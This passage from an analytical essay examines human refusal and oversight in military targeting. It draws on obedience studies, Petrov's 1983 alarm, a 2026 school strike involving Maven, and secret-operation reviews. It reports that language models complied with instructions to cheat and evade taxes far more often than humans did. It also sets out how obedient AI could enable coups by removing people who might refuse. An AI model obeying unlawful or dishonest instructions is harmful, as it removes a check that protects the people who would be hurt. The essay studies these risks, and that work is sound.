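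The researchers then had people write instructions in ordinary English for both human agents and language models. In the die-roll task, people did not ask the models for significantly more cheating than they asked of the humans. But the models were more likely to follow instructions to cheat fully. They followed about 95% of these in the die-roll task and 60% in a task about tax evasion. Human agents followed roughly 25–40% across the two tasks, although they earned more by complying.

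Petty cheating is very different from war, and delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports the opposite effect in a game where players must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. Köbis and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may comply less.

### What the laboratory leaves out

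None of these experiments can show how many soldiers would refuse an unlawful order. The participants were mostly civilians who dealt briefly with a stranger and could leave without punishment. Soldiers learn some law and have a legal duty to disobey criminal orders, which should make them more likely to refuse, but the risk of prison for a mistaken refusal and their dependence on comrades for their lives should have the opposite effect. Milgram's figures are also uncertain. Haslam and colleagues note that many of his volunteers seem to have doubted that the shocks were real, and that the experimenter often pressed them harder than the published script allowed.

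Psychologists also disagree about why people obey. Milgram thought that his volunteers came to see themselves as instruments of someone else's will. *Shock Treatment* argues instead that people who do harm under orders often believe in the cause and show initiative in serving it. If that is right, giving officers a complete view of an operation would produce fewer refusals than one might hope, because many would approve of what they saw.

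The laboratory studies are most misleading about what people in a divided chain know. Milgram's volunteers could usually hear the victim, and Caspar's could watch the victim's hand twitch on a screen. Their results show how willing people are to refuse when they can see or hear the harm, which the lawyer and crew in the running example cannot.

### Stanislav Petrov's alarm

The most cited case of human refusal is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel. He was on duty at an early-warning centre on 26 September 1983 when the satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. According to Arab News, he broke protocol and did not report the alert as a confirmed attack. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the false alert.

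Petrov did not know that the alarm was false. He had only minutes to judge it, but that was enough time to notice that the number of missiles the system reported did not fit his general knowledge of what an attack ought to look like.

Petrov could withhold a confirmation that his superiors would have used to decide whether to launch missiles, but he could not order or forbid a launch himself. Nobody knows what Soviet leaders would have done with a confirmed report, although Arab News states that he prevented a mistaken nuclear strike. Petrov told the BBC that if he had sent such a report up the chain, "nobody would have said a word against it". This suggests that nobody above him was likely to question the alarm, but it does not show that a launch would have followed.

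He also did not refuse an unlawful order. Passing on an alarm is lawful and looks harmless, so the duty to disobey such orders would not have protected him.

In a more divided chain, Petrov could easily have had no chance to question the alarm. If the officer confirming it had received only the message "attack detected", because another officer counted the missiles or because the number was secret, he would have had no reason to doubt it. An automated system that forwarded every high-confidence alert would have forwarded this one too. Programmers could have added a rule to question small attacks, but they would have had to think of it in advance, while Petrov thought of it when he saw that the alert showed only five missiles.

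One famous success is also weak evidence of how often such judgement works. "They were lucky it was me on shift that night," Petrov said, which implies that another officer might have followed the protocol. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ray Ramos, a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, recalls a decision that went wrong during a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all pointed to enemy movement. He authorised fire, but it hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

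Ramos concludes that machines compute but do not judge, and that people should keep the decision to kill. His own story supports the narrower point that software can give a person a reason to refuse an order as well as take one away. Petrov could doubt the alarm because two things he knew conflicted, while the reports Ramos received all agreed. Ramos accepts that the outcome might have been different if software had flagged contradictions.

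### When software replaces the people who could refuse

Political leaders have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people could refuse. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. If obedient software did the work of soldiers and officials, a leader could use force unlawfully without needing many people to cooperate.

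An obvious objection is that refusals are rare. But a rare refusal can still matter when an operation needs many people. If each of m people has a chance r of refusing an unlawful order, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is:

1 − (1 − r)ᵐ

If r, the chance that any one person refuses, is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one refusal is about 86% among 2,000 people and 2% among 20. The value of r is invented, but the staff sizes come from the comparison between an Army corps using Maven (20 people) and its counterpart in 2003 (2,000). Secrecy lowers the chance of a refusal in the same way as automation. If an operation needs 2,000 people but only 20 of them can see that it is unlawful, the chance is again about 2%.

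The formula overstates the power of refusal. One refusal stops an operation only if the leader cannot find a replacement, and leaders can choose their subordinates. In an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, people who needed an agent to share out money tended to choose the agents who gave away the least. People also do not decide independently, although this can make refusal more likely. Milgram's volunteers refused more often after two of their peers had refused to continue.

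A second objection is that soldiers commit crimes that nobody ordered. In March 2012 the American staff sergeant Robert Bales left his base in Afghanistan at night and murdered 16 villagers. Software does not take revenge, so replacing some soldiers with it could save lives. The argument about political leaders does not cancel this benefit. But a leader whom nobody can refuse can do harm on a larger scale than a soldier acting alone, because the leader commands the whole force and the soldier can harm only the people within reach.

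Automation may also affect the people who give the orders. The political theorist Elke Schwarz told Arab News that AI can obscure people's sense of responsibility for mistakes and so make them more willing to use force. Caspar and colleagues found little sign of this when a machine only carried out the order. Commanders asked for almost the same number of shocks from the robot as from the human, and in the second study they felt more responsible when they used the robot. These findings may not apply to targeting software, which shapes the decision before the commander makes it. The experiment also could not measure the effect of replacing a person who might refuse, because the human who gave the shocks was working with the experimenters and always obeyed.

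The best reply to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar is that developers could build software that declines unlawful orders. The threat of a court martial would not deter it from refusing, and it could apply the same standard at any hour. Köbis and colleagues tried a modest version of this by adding warnings to the models' instructions. A general reminder about honesty made GPT-4 refuse most requests to cheat on the die rolls, but the three other models mostly kept complying. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, worked best. But whoever wrote such a ban would have to foresee the particular wrong, and anyone who controlled the message could delete the ban.

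Deciding who controls the software is harder than settling the wording. A leader who controls a program can change every copy with one update, whereas overcoming the doubts of 2,000 people requires persuading, threatening or replacing many of them, and some may tell others. Software would therefore preserve the check only if somebody outside the leader's control could prevent that change, much as human refusers need rules that protect them when they halt an operation.

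Such a program would also need information showing that an order was unlawful. Without access to the secret footage, it would have no more reason than the target officer to refuse the strike on the building beside the barracks.

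## The Minab school strike, followed along the chain

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and American records listed it as part of the base. The case is close to the running example, except that nobody needed access to a secret programme to identify the building. The school had its own website, according to the Reuters report *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026).

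The Pentagon has not released its inquiry, so nearly everything known about the decision comes from unnamed officials. Officials involved in the inquiry described it in interviews that the Los Angeles Times published, and three people familiar with the decisions spoke to CNN. Many other outlets' reports are based on these two accounts.

Sources also disagree about the number of dead. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers, and Iranian officials have spoken of more than 175 dead. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) cites the most detailed of these counts, by the general prosecutor in Minab, who in April put the dead at 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a pregnant teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a technician at a nearby clinic.

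### A record that had gone out of date

The school building once belonged to the base. According to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, while images from 2016 show a fence around the school and a separate entrance. The Los Angeles Times describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings. The American entry may therefore have been correct when it was made and become outdated as the site changed.

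This risk is built into the way target records are kept. A former senior defence official quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said that specialist analysts designate buildings as targets years in advance, with layers of oversight. But the official said nobody may review an entry again until someone considers a strike. The older intelligence on Iran came from the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) and MARS, an AI-supported platform that will eventually replace it. Harici, a Turkish site that relayed CNN's report, adds that MIDB dates from the 1980s and depends on people typing in data, and that the move to MARS was years behind schedule.

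One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a separate tool that did not feed the main database. A source told CNN that the finding never reached decision-makers (Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). On the three tests, this analyst had at least part of the decisive knowledge and could judge it, but had no authority over a target list and apparently no reliable way to alert anyone who did.

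It is unclear how much a reader could have learned from the note. Officials spoke of remarks about modifications to the site. Senator Tim Kaine (2026), in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, makes the stronger claim that there were concerns about the accuracy of the military classification itself. If the note recorded only a new wall and gate, connecting the two systems would have given target staff a reason to look again, but would not have shown them what the site was now used for. Kaine also writes that the military kept revalidating the school as a target despite the analyst's concerns. If so, reviewers confirmed the entry after it had become false, probably by reading the same record.

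### A list prepared in a hurry

In the last days of February, the administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets. Central Command's planners wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before Tehran could respond, and the Guard's navy was a high priority. The school, still classified as a Guard facility, went into Maven with the other potential targets and came out among those recommended for the first day.

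Analysts had not updated every record by then. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old, and that analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat sites first. That order makes sense if the main worry is missing the enemy, since a missile launcher can move. But the people inside a building can change while its coordinates stay the same, so leaving its record until last could still put civilians at risk.

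Maven had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff also expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though officials said it was not clear why. A Palantir spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

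No published evidence contradicts Palantir on that last point. An analysis in Just Security reports that the investigation considered whether an AI-assisted system had caused the error, but officials called this unlikely. Newser, summarising a report by Semafor, says that former military officials and others blamed human mistakes throughout the targeting chain. The inquiry's reported criticism of "overreliance" on AI is compatible with these accounts. Software that accurately displays a false record has not malfunctioned, but staff can still rely on it too much if they believe that somebody or something has checked the record.

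The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Anthropic's Claude model was used inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. If so, AI was used heavily to compile the target list, but that would not explain the mistake, because the site was already misclassified when it entered Maven.

After the strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that reviews the underlying intelligence again and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the matter, who said it had already caught some anomalies. The check that staff had imagined could therefore be built. It might have caught this error if it had also covered the 2019 note or recent imagery, but not if it had only compared entries within the main database, where nothing contradicted the word "military".

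The target staff fail the knowledge test, as their counterparts do in the running example. They also had limited capacity, since they had little time and some of them thought the software was doing part of the checking. They presumably had the authority to leave a doubtful site off the list, but they could make little use of it without a reason to doubt the site.

### The officers who could have waited

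In July, CNN reported that messages in the system for developing targets indicated that information on some sites was years old and needed rechecking, and that a senior officer had to approve adding any such site to the strike list (sofokleous10.gr, 2026, a Greek site that carried the report). Senior commanders approved some of these sites anyway, including the school. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", and that the decision contributed directly to the strike. The White House replied that the investigation was continuing, and Central Command declined to comment.

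If the report is accurate, these officers came closer to meaningful control than anyone else in the chain. They had the authority to keep the site off the list. They did not know it was a school, but they could have known that nobody had verified the record recently, which is what a careful person would need to know to ask for a check. They are like the reviewer who has read an audit of bad records and approves one anyway.

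Their capacity is harder to assess. An officer may have approved the school individually or waived the warnings for a large group of sites at once. With so much of the intelligence out of date, warnings were probably common, and a warning on hundreds of entries does not show which one is a school. Rechecking them all before the deadline might have been impossible. Waiting was the other option, since the building would still have been there on the second or third day, although the planners could answer that the naval base had to be hit before it could respond. Admiral Cooper testified in May that the school was located on an active cruise missile base. This explains why it was urgent to hit the base, but not why it was urgent to hit a building with its own fence and entrance.

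The warnings also seem to conflict with the account that staff expected Maven to flag stale data. Both can be true if the warnings appeared in the databases and some of the staff looked mainly at Maven, or if the staff who assembled the list never saw the warnings that the senior officers set aside. The unreleased report may settle this.

Officials have said little about the lawyers who reviewed the target. If the file described a Revolutionary Guard facility, those lawyers were in the same position as the lawyer in the running example.

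Just Security reports that ships launched the missiles, so the crews could not see the building. According to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2026), the inquiry was to interview everyone involved, from planners and commanders to those who carried out the strike.

Two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that the Americans did not cross-check or discuss this target beforehand with the Israeli military, which was fighting the same war. Nobody has established that Israel's records were any better, but they might at least have contained different mistakes.

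### A review that nobody requested

The Pentagon set up the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme to find civilians near its targets in 2022, the year after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. The programme placed staff in the regional commands, where they studied daily life in combat zones and sometimes acted as a "red team" that argued against strikes.

Hegseth dismantled most of the civilian-protection programme in 2025. ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that he first asked the top commanders to choose from three options: cut 65% of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or close the programme. Nine commanders chose the smallest cut, and two rejected all three options. Central Command warned in a memo that cuts would bring "an increased risk of target misidentification". It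 wanted to keep its 16 staff and said it needed at least nine, but it had one by the start of the Iran war.

CNN's sources and officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times said the team previously had ten people, not 16. In every account, one person remained. Straight Arrow News adds that the department later refilled a few of the posts to help with the Iran campaign. ProPublica reports that the number of people in such roles across the whole Pentagon fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time.

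No member of the team reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this to the staffing cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. A larger team would not have helped if commanders had still kept it out of the planning. The review was not compulsory, although it had become routine in recent years. On the three tests of knowledge, capacity and authority, the remaining adviser is not reported to have known anything about the target, could not realistically have reviewed a list of that size, and had at most the authority to advise.

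The officials could not tell whether such a review would have caught the error, but there are good reasons to think it could have. These specialists start by mapping the civilians in an area, so they would have drawn on sources other than the target database. The school had a website and a painted playground, so it would not have been hard to find.

The size of the list is the main reason for doubt. Ten people dividing up 1,000 targets and spending an hour on each would have needed ten days at ten hours a day, and one person would have needed 100. Spending five minutes per target on a current map and a web search would have taken the ten people about eight hours, or one person a little over eight days. A full team could thus have given every target a quick check, even in a hurry. But it might have saved its time for sites that looked doubtful, and a facility listed as belonging to the Guard's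 navy may not have looked doubtful.

### How much of the failure was secrecy

Several failures had to coincide for the missiles to hit the school, and correcting some of them would probably have done more to prevent this than correcting others. The judgements in this table are estimates based on the published accounts, not findings of the inquiry.

| If only this had been different | Would it have saved the school? |
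|---|---|
| The 2019 note had reached the main database | Probably, if it made clear that the building had a new use |
| Somebody had rechecked each flagged record before approving it | Probably, because current images and the website showed a school |
| Planners had had another week | Only if they had spent some of it on fixed sites |
| Central Command had kept its whole civilian-harm team | Only if commanders had involved the team and it had looked at this site |
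| Staff had not expected Maven to flag old data | Perhaps, if they had then checked the age of the records themselves |

None of these changes would have required opening a compartment. The published accounts do not suggest that the analyst's note was too secret for target staff to read. Two systems were not connected, and nobody passed the information between them. The school was also visible on commercial satellite images. As in the first version of the running example, information was fragmented without deliberate compartments.

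The distinction matters for responsibility, because commanders can hardly claim that evidence was not reasonably available when it was on the internet and the targeting system had recommended a new check. It also matters for the remedy, because loosening the rules on special access programmes would not have corrected the MIDB entry.

Secrecy may still have contributed in ways that outsiders cannot see. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Zachary Cohen reports that officials told CNN the Pentagon and Central Command had increasingly restricted planning details that the armed services used to share widely. "I've never seen it used on stuff like this," one of them said. When fewer people read a target list, someone is less likely to notice a mistake. But the officials did not say that these restrictions kept anyone from reviewing the school.

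### Secrecy after the strike

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible. Within a week, analysts finished the first two stages of the battle damage assessment, which cover whether the weapon hit the intended target and what it damaged. After a noteworthy strike, the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always carries out a third stage, a review of all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered that review by early July.

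A US official told CNN that the separate inquiry was meant to replace the third stage because the case needed an investigator with no connection to the agencies involved. This argument has some merit, since the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the outdated information and would have been reviewing its own work. Cohen's other sources said both reviews could have run at the same time. One of them suspected another motive. In 2025 the agency had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear sites, and its director later lost his job.

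A general from outside Central Command led the inquiry and submitted the findings in April. Central Command kept the report and, according to CNN's sources, "locked down" information from interviews so that only a handful of officers could see it. The US official attributed the delay to the need to examine failures that went back years. Still, the command that carried out the strike controlled the evidence about it. Meanwhile, other officers were approving further strikes in Iran, perhaps with records of the same age and quality. The findings could have given them a reason to check those records.

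The New York Times (2026) reported in March that people briefed on the investigation could not yet say who had failed to verify the data. The public still does not know. Trump said on 24 June, "I don't think it was us," and in July he doubted that anyone could ever say what happened.

Members of Congress have tried several ways of getting the report:

- In June, senators sought to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon submitted it, as ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026) describes.
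- On 13 July, more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified version within a week, together with a plan to prevent a repetition.
- On 24 July, Kaine asked how analysts can formally report concerns about a target, and what happens after they do. He set a deadline of 14 August.
- On 8 October, more than 70 Democratic lawmakers pressed Hegseth for answers about civilian casualties in Iran.

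A Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, reports that Hegseth's advisers had told some Pentagon personnel the report would not come out before the 3 November elections. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. The House committee's defence bill would require the department to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it, so the department could delay handing it over by not declaring it complete. The Senate's draft also seeks the report's release.

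In September, the Republican congressman Thomas Massie introduced a resolution to impeach Hegseth, citing the school strike. Hegseth dismissed the effort to remove him as political and said he took full responsibility for the operations, according to the Egyptian site elbalad.news. The Russian site 72news.ru reported that, as of 22 November, the United States had still not said what caused the strike.

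### Findings from outside the command

The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran, working without the Pentagon's report, said that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to conclude that the Minab strike and another US attack on the same day amounted to war crimes. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report.

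The first part of the finding is easier to defend. Human Rights Watch had already argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. A war crime is a more serious charge, since an honest mistake is not usually one. The phrase "beyond negligence" suggests recklessness, which means that someone knew of a serious risk and went ahead. International lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. CNN's report of ignored warnings would be important evidence of recklessness if investigators could confirm which officer saw what. "Reasonable grounds" is also a lower standard than the proof a criminal court requires.

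A report by the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), dated 13 May, examined how effectively the department had carried out its 2022 civilian-harm plan, but did not examine the strike. It found progress until 2025, including a steering committee and a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that this changed after February 2025, when the acting head of policy and the Army secretary proposed major alterations to the plan. Hegseth never announced a decision on the proposals, but officials were in effect shutting down parts of the plan.

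Congress had written civilian-harm duties into law, and in May 2025 the department asked Congress to repeal them. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* quotes Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, telling the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." In July, ten Democratic lawmakers made a similar complaint in a letter that The Intercept (2026) reported.

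The review also noted that the military had stopped funding a database that tracks civilian harm. On the day the report came out, according to The Intercept, Admiral Cooper said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. A former chief of harm assessments at the Center of Excellence called the report a "whitewash" that understated the damage. According to Just Security, the administration had dismissed the previous inspector general, and some question the office's independence because of his successor's earlier ties to the administration. If anything, those ties make the report's criticisms of the department more credible.

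This evaluation shows that the Pentagon ended much of a safeguard required by law without a publicly announced decision. It cannot show that the cuts caused the deaths in Minab, because the office began it at the end of 2024, more than a year before the strike. The department may now restore part of the safeguard. In April, its policy chief, Elbridge Colby, proposed a programme of 70 full-time staff, about 35% of the earlier number, with civilian-harm teams again in every regional command. ProPublica reports that the commanders Hegseth had polled supported the plan.

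## Legal and operational review inside a secret operation

The Minab case is a poor guide to operations whose planners restrict who may know about them, because anyone could have learned from the internet that the building was a school. In a secret operation, the planners also choose the reviewers. Someone still has to ask whether the plan will work and is lawful, but may have to do so without the colleagues who would normally help.

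### Why planners keep the circle small

A raid usually depends on surprise. A leak endangers the troops, and hostage-takers who hear of a rescue can move or kill the hostages. An agent may be killed because a report contains something only that agent could have known.

When an operation is secret, fewer people can find mistakes in it. In *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from her book *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks argues that secrecy can lower the quality of a policy because fewer people develop it, and can help officials hide their missteps.

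A planner who is thinking of admitting one more reviewer could compare the two risks. Let f be the chance that the plan has a fatal flaw the planners have missed, c the chance that the reviewer finds it in time, and p the chance that telling the reviewer exposes the operation. If exposure would be as disastrous as the flaw, the reviewer is worth admitting when:

f × c > p

With invented values of 20% for f and 25% for c, the product is 5%, so the planner should admit the reviewer unless the risk of exposure is above 1 in 20. If exposure would be five times as bad as the flaw, the limit falls to 1 in 100, which is still more risk than a vetted senior officer should pose. The case for each further reviewer is weaker, because the risks of exposure add up and the new reviewer may only find what the others have found. But planners may also refuse reviewers who are worth having, because people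 will blame whoever let more people see the plan if it leaks, while nobody can identify the reviewer who would have caught the flaw.

Planners of three American operations faced this choice in different ways. None of the three cases turned on AI.

### The Iran hostage rescue

In November 1979, Iranian militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. On 24 April 1980, eight helicopters left the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* on a rescue mission, flying first to a landing site in the Iranian desert called Desert One, about 600 nautical miles away. The next stage needed six working helicopters. One crew abandoned their helicopter in the desert, another turned back, and a third helicopter broke down at the site. Only five were left, so the commanders cancelled the mission. During the withdrawal, a helicopter hit a transport plane and eight American servicemen died.

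Admiral James Holloway led a review by six senior officers, none of whom had known about the rescue mission beforehand. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980) is the public version of their findings. Early on, the planners had considered asking a few people with special operations experience to criticise the plan as it developed. They decided against it to keep the secret, so they reviewed their own work. The Joint Chiefs, who lead the armed services, heard three briefings on the plan, but no "murder board" of critics had looked for flaws in it first, and the Chiefs did without the staff who normally help them review plans. As far as Holloway's group could tell, nobody issued a complete written plan before the mission, so the Chiefs had none to study on their own.

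Secrecy also prevented direct contact between the weather forecasters and the aircrews. The forecasters knew that fine dust sometimes hangs in the air over that part of Iran, and had a table of how often it occurred in each place and month. An intelligence officer carried weather information to the training sites, and the pilots could not question the people who had produced it. When the helicopters flew into the dust, the pilots were surprised and did not know how far it stretched.

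One helicopter pilot turned back after some of his instruments failed. He was within 25 minutes of clear air, and later said he would probably have continued if he had known that the weather at Desert One was good. The crew of the leading transport plane knew this, but nobody told him. With his helicopter, the force would have had the six it needed.

Looser clearance rules would not have fixed all of this. Radio silence, meant to stop Iranians from listening in, was the main reason the pilot did not get the news about Desert One. The forecast for that night also did not predict the dust, so talking with the forecasters could have taught the pilots only that dust was possible. Holloway's group thought such talks would have made a warning more likely, but did not claim they would have saved the mission. Even with six helicopters, the force would have started the next stage late, with fewer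 hours of darkness left.

The group called the amount of secrecy its most controversial issue. It accepted that the rescue depended on surprise, and noted that the secret had held until the aircraft left Iran. Some people at the edge of the operation had guessed what was coming and kept quiet. But the group concluded that most of its suggested changes, including an independent review of the plan, could be made without endangering the secret. It wanted "selective disclosure rather than minimum disclosure", meaning that planners should decide who could improve the operation by knowing more, instead of telling each person as little as possible.

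Senior officers made this judgement with hindsight, writing for the Joint Chiefs, who had approved the plan. Nobody can know whether a wider circle would have leaked. William Odom, an Army officer on the White House's National Security Council staff, read the classified version and thought the officers had hedged to avoid blaming individuals. He wrote in *Memorandum From William Odom of the National Security Council Staff* that secrecy had made most of the other major problems worse, although he found the group too hard on some aspects of security. He also blamed rivalry between the services and unclear lines of command. He had watched one of the briefings to the Chiefs and wondered how they could know what they claimed to know about the plan's chances. Odom accepted some blame for encouraging confidence in the mission, but added that he had been kept out of the final briefings.

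### The lawyers for the bin Laden raid

In 2011, the Obama administration planned an attack on a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, where the CIA thought Osama bin Laden was hiding. Charlie Savage described the legal work in *Before bin Laden Raid, Obama Administration's Secret Legal Deliberations* (Anchorage Daily News, 2015; first published in The New York Times). Four lawyers did most of the work: the CIA's general counsel, Stephen Preston, and the chief legal advisers to the National Security Council, the Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs. The White House did not allow them to consult their aides or the Attorney General, Eric Holder. They did their own research and sent drafts to one another by courier.

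Preston and the council's adviser, Mary DeRosa, had known about the compound for more than six months. Before the two military lawyers were allowed to know about it, Preston and DeRosa visited them and asked what legal issues would arise if the government found "a very high-value target". The conversation was so vague that Preston told DeRosa the military lawyers would have to learn the secret if they were going to help. The lawyer in the running example, who is asked only about a storehouse, also lacks information but does not realize it.

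Once briefed, the four were better placed than most legal reviewers, because they knew what the operation was and had about five weeks to think about it. But they had no one outside the group to tell them if they were wrong. One hard question was whether the United States had to ask Pakistan first. International law generally forbids a state from using force in another country without its consent. Some governments recognise an exception if the other country is unwilling or unable to deal with a threat, but the lawyers knew of no case in which a state had relied on it without asking first. They concluded that the United States did not have to ask, because Pakistan's intelligence service might warn bin Laden.

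Days before the raid on Osama bin Laden, the head of the National Counterterrorism Center suggested telling Attorney General Eric Holder. The national security adviser, Tom Donilon, saw no need, and Holder learned of the raid only the day before it happened, after the legal questions had been settled. Martin Lederman, a former Justice Department lawyer, defended most of the process in Just Security and called the lawyers' conclusions sound or at least reasonable. He pointed out that the Justice Department often has no part in reviewing military operations. His one doubt was about excluding it from this review, because the legal question about Pakistan was difficult and the answer would set a precedent. The law professor Jack Goldsmith found the exclusion "very hard to understand or justify".

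It is uncertain whether Holder's department would have changed the advice. Officials told Savage that the four lawyers believed the President could choose to violate international law in a covert action. Dorf on Law's *Why Didn't Obama Ask OLC About the bin Laden Raid?* (2015) argues that the department's Office of Legal Counsel would probably not have told Obama that the treaty in question did not legally constrain him. But as Lederman notes, the same office had written in 1989 that a president could lawfully act against that treaty. A second legal review may reach the same conclusion as the first when both groups of lawyers were trained on the same precedents.

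Fear of leaks was a good reason to exclude dozens of lawyers, but it was a weaker reason to exclude the Attorney General. By the end, the White House had let its own counsel and two career lawyers into the secret. The CIA's director had also told several members of Congress without permission, and the operation still did not leak.

The review was partly preparation for criticism. The lawyers wrote five memos shortly before the raid, and Preston said that they might have to explain their conclusions, "particularly if the operation goes terribly badly". Written memos make it harder to invent reasons later, but the lawyers wrote these after they had settled their answers. The lawyers were also prepared to accept an alternative plan to bomb the compound, which would have killed dozens of civilians nearby. Political leaders rejected that plan, and Donilon said that the danger to innocent people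 was a key reason.

### The Baghuz strike

On 18 March 2019, American aircraft bombed a crowd near the Syrian town of Baghuz, where the last fighters of Islamic State were trapped with thousands of women and children. A secret special operations unit, Task Force 9, had ordered the attack. According to The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians in Syria* (2021), the unit's officer had seen no civilians in footage from a standard-definition drone. A high-definition drone was flying over the same place, and staff at the American air operations centre in Qatar were watching women and children in its footage. The task force had not told them a strike was coming, and one analyst typed a message asking who had dropped the bomb.

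The Baghuz strike is the closest real case to the version of the running example in which a secret programme films civilians outside the building. The people with the better pictures, which came from a second drone, did not know about the strike. US Central Command's statement, reproduced in Just Security's *Centcom's Full Statement on Baghuz Strike* (2021), confirms that the strike cell that ordered it did not know about the second drone.

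Urgency, as well as secrecy, limited review. Troops in immediate danger may call for a strike without the usual checks by lawyers and analysts. Central Command said that Syrian allies were about to lose their position and had asked for help, and that both they and nearby American troops had reported no civilians. But the Times reports that by late 2018 the task force was claiming self-defence for about 80% of its strikes, although its soldiers were usually well behind the front line. If so, claims of urgency had become a routine way to bypass review.

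Accounts of the attack differ. Central Command said that the attack killed 16 fighters and at least four civilians, and that investigators could not classify more than 60 other casualties. The Times's sources described footage of two or three armed men who did not seem to be fighting. The newspaper reported that two 2,000-pound bombs were used. Central Command had at first said the same, but later corrected this to three 500-pound bombs and nothing larger.

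General Michael Garrett examined the strike again for the Secretary of Defense. The published summary, U.S. Army Forces Command's *Review of the Civilian Casualty Incident that Occurred on 18 March 2019* (2022), clears the commander of breaking the law of war. The commander had asked repeatedly about civilians and, "through no fault of his own", relied on data that was not fully accurate. Garrett said the law required him to judge the commander by what was known at the time.

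That may be fair to the commander, but it leaves open who should have connected the strike cell to the drone. An earlier investigation had recommended that the cell coordinate with any surveillance aircraft in the area, and the military adopted the rule. In Just Security's view, this is an admission that the precaution was feasible before the strike. That inference is too hasty for an officer with minutes to decide, but it is sound for whoever set up the cell, who could have written a standing rule before any battle to ask which drones were overhead.

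The same divisions hampered review after the strike. The task force assessed its own attack and found it lawful. In Qatar, the Air Force lawyer Dean Korsak told units to preserve the video and reported a possible war crime. He pressed his superiors for months, then complained to the Pentagon's inspector general. Gene Tate, who worked on the complaint in the inspector general's office, said that Central Command was slow to hand over evidence and that he never found the footage from the task force's own drone. He saw one copy of the casualty report in which a task force lawyer and an operations officer wrote that a violation might have taken place, and another that omitted this opinion. He said the office later forced him out for criticising its inaction. A spokesperson disputed his account, saying that the office had promptly alerted Central Command and later told criminal investigators.

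Garrett judged Korsak's complaint unsubstantiated and found late reporting but no concealment. He also rejected the idea that the military has an inherent conflict of interest when it investigates civilian deaths. CIVIC, which campaigns to protect civilians in war, objected that the military was asking the public to trust its investigation of its own conduct. Human Rights Watch (2022) notes that the Pentagon published only an executive summary. That summary does not mention the second drone, the detail that matters most for human control, so outsiders cannot tell how Garrett weighed it.

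### Clearances for the operation and for the model

When an operation uses AI, a reviewer may also not be allowed to see facts about the model. To judge a recommendation, the reviewer needs to know what data the model was trained on, how it did in tests and what it tends to get wrong. The military has a good reason to keep these facts secret, since an enemy could use a list of the model's mistakes to hide from it. A lawyer could therefore have clearance for the whole operation and still not be allowed to see the test report on the software that recommended its targets.

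Suppose image-recognition software had labelled the building beside the barracks a storehouse, and an engineer had warned in the software's test report that it could confuse storehouses with workshops where civilians work. The lawyer, who has no access to the report, would have no reason to doubt the label. The engineer might be cleared for the model but not for the operation, and would never learn that anyone had used it on this building. Like the two groups at Baghuz, the lawyer and the engineer would each have only part of the information needed for the decision.

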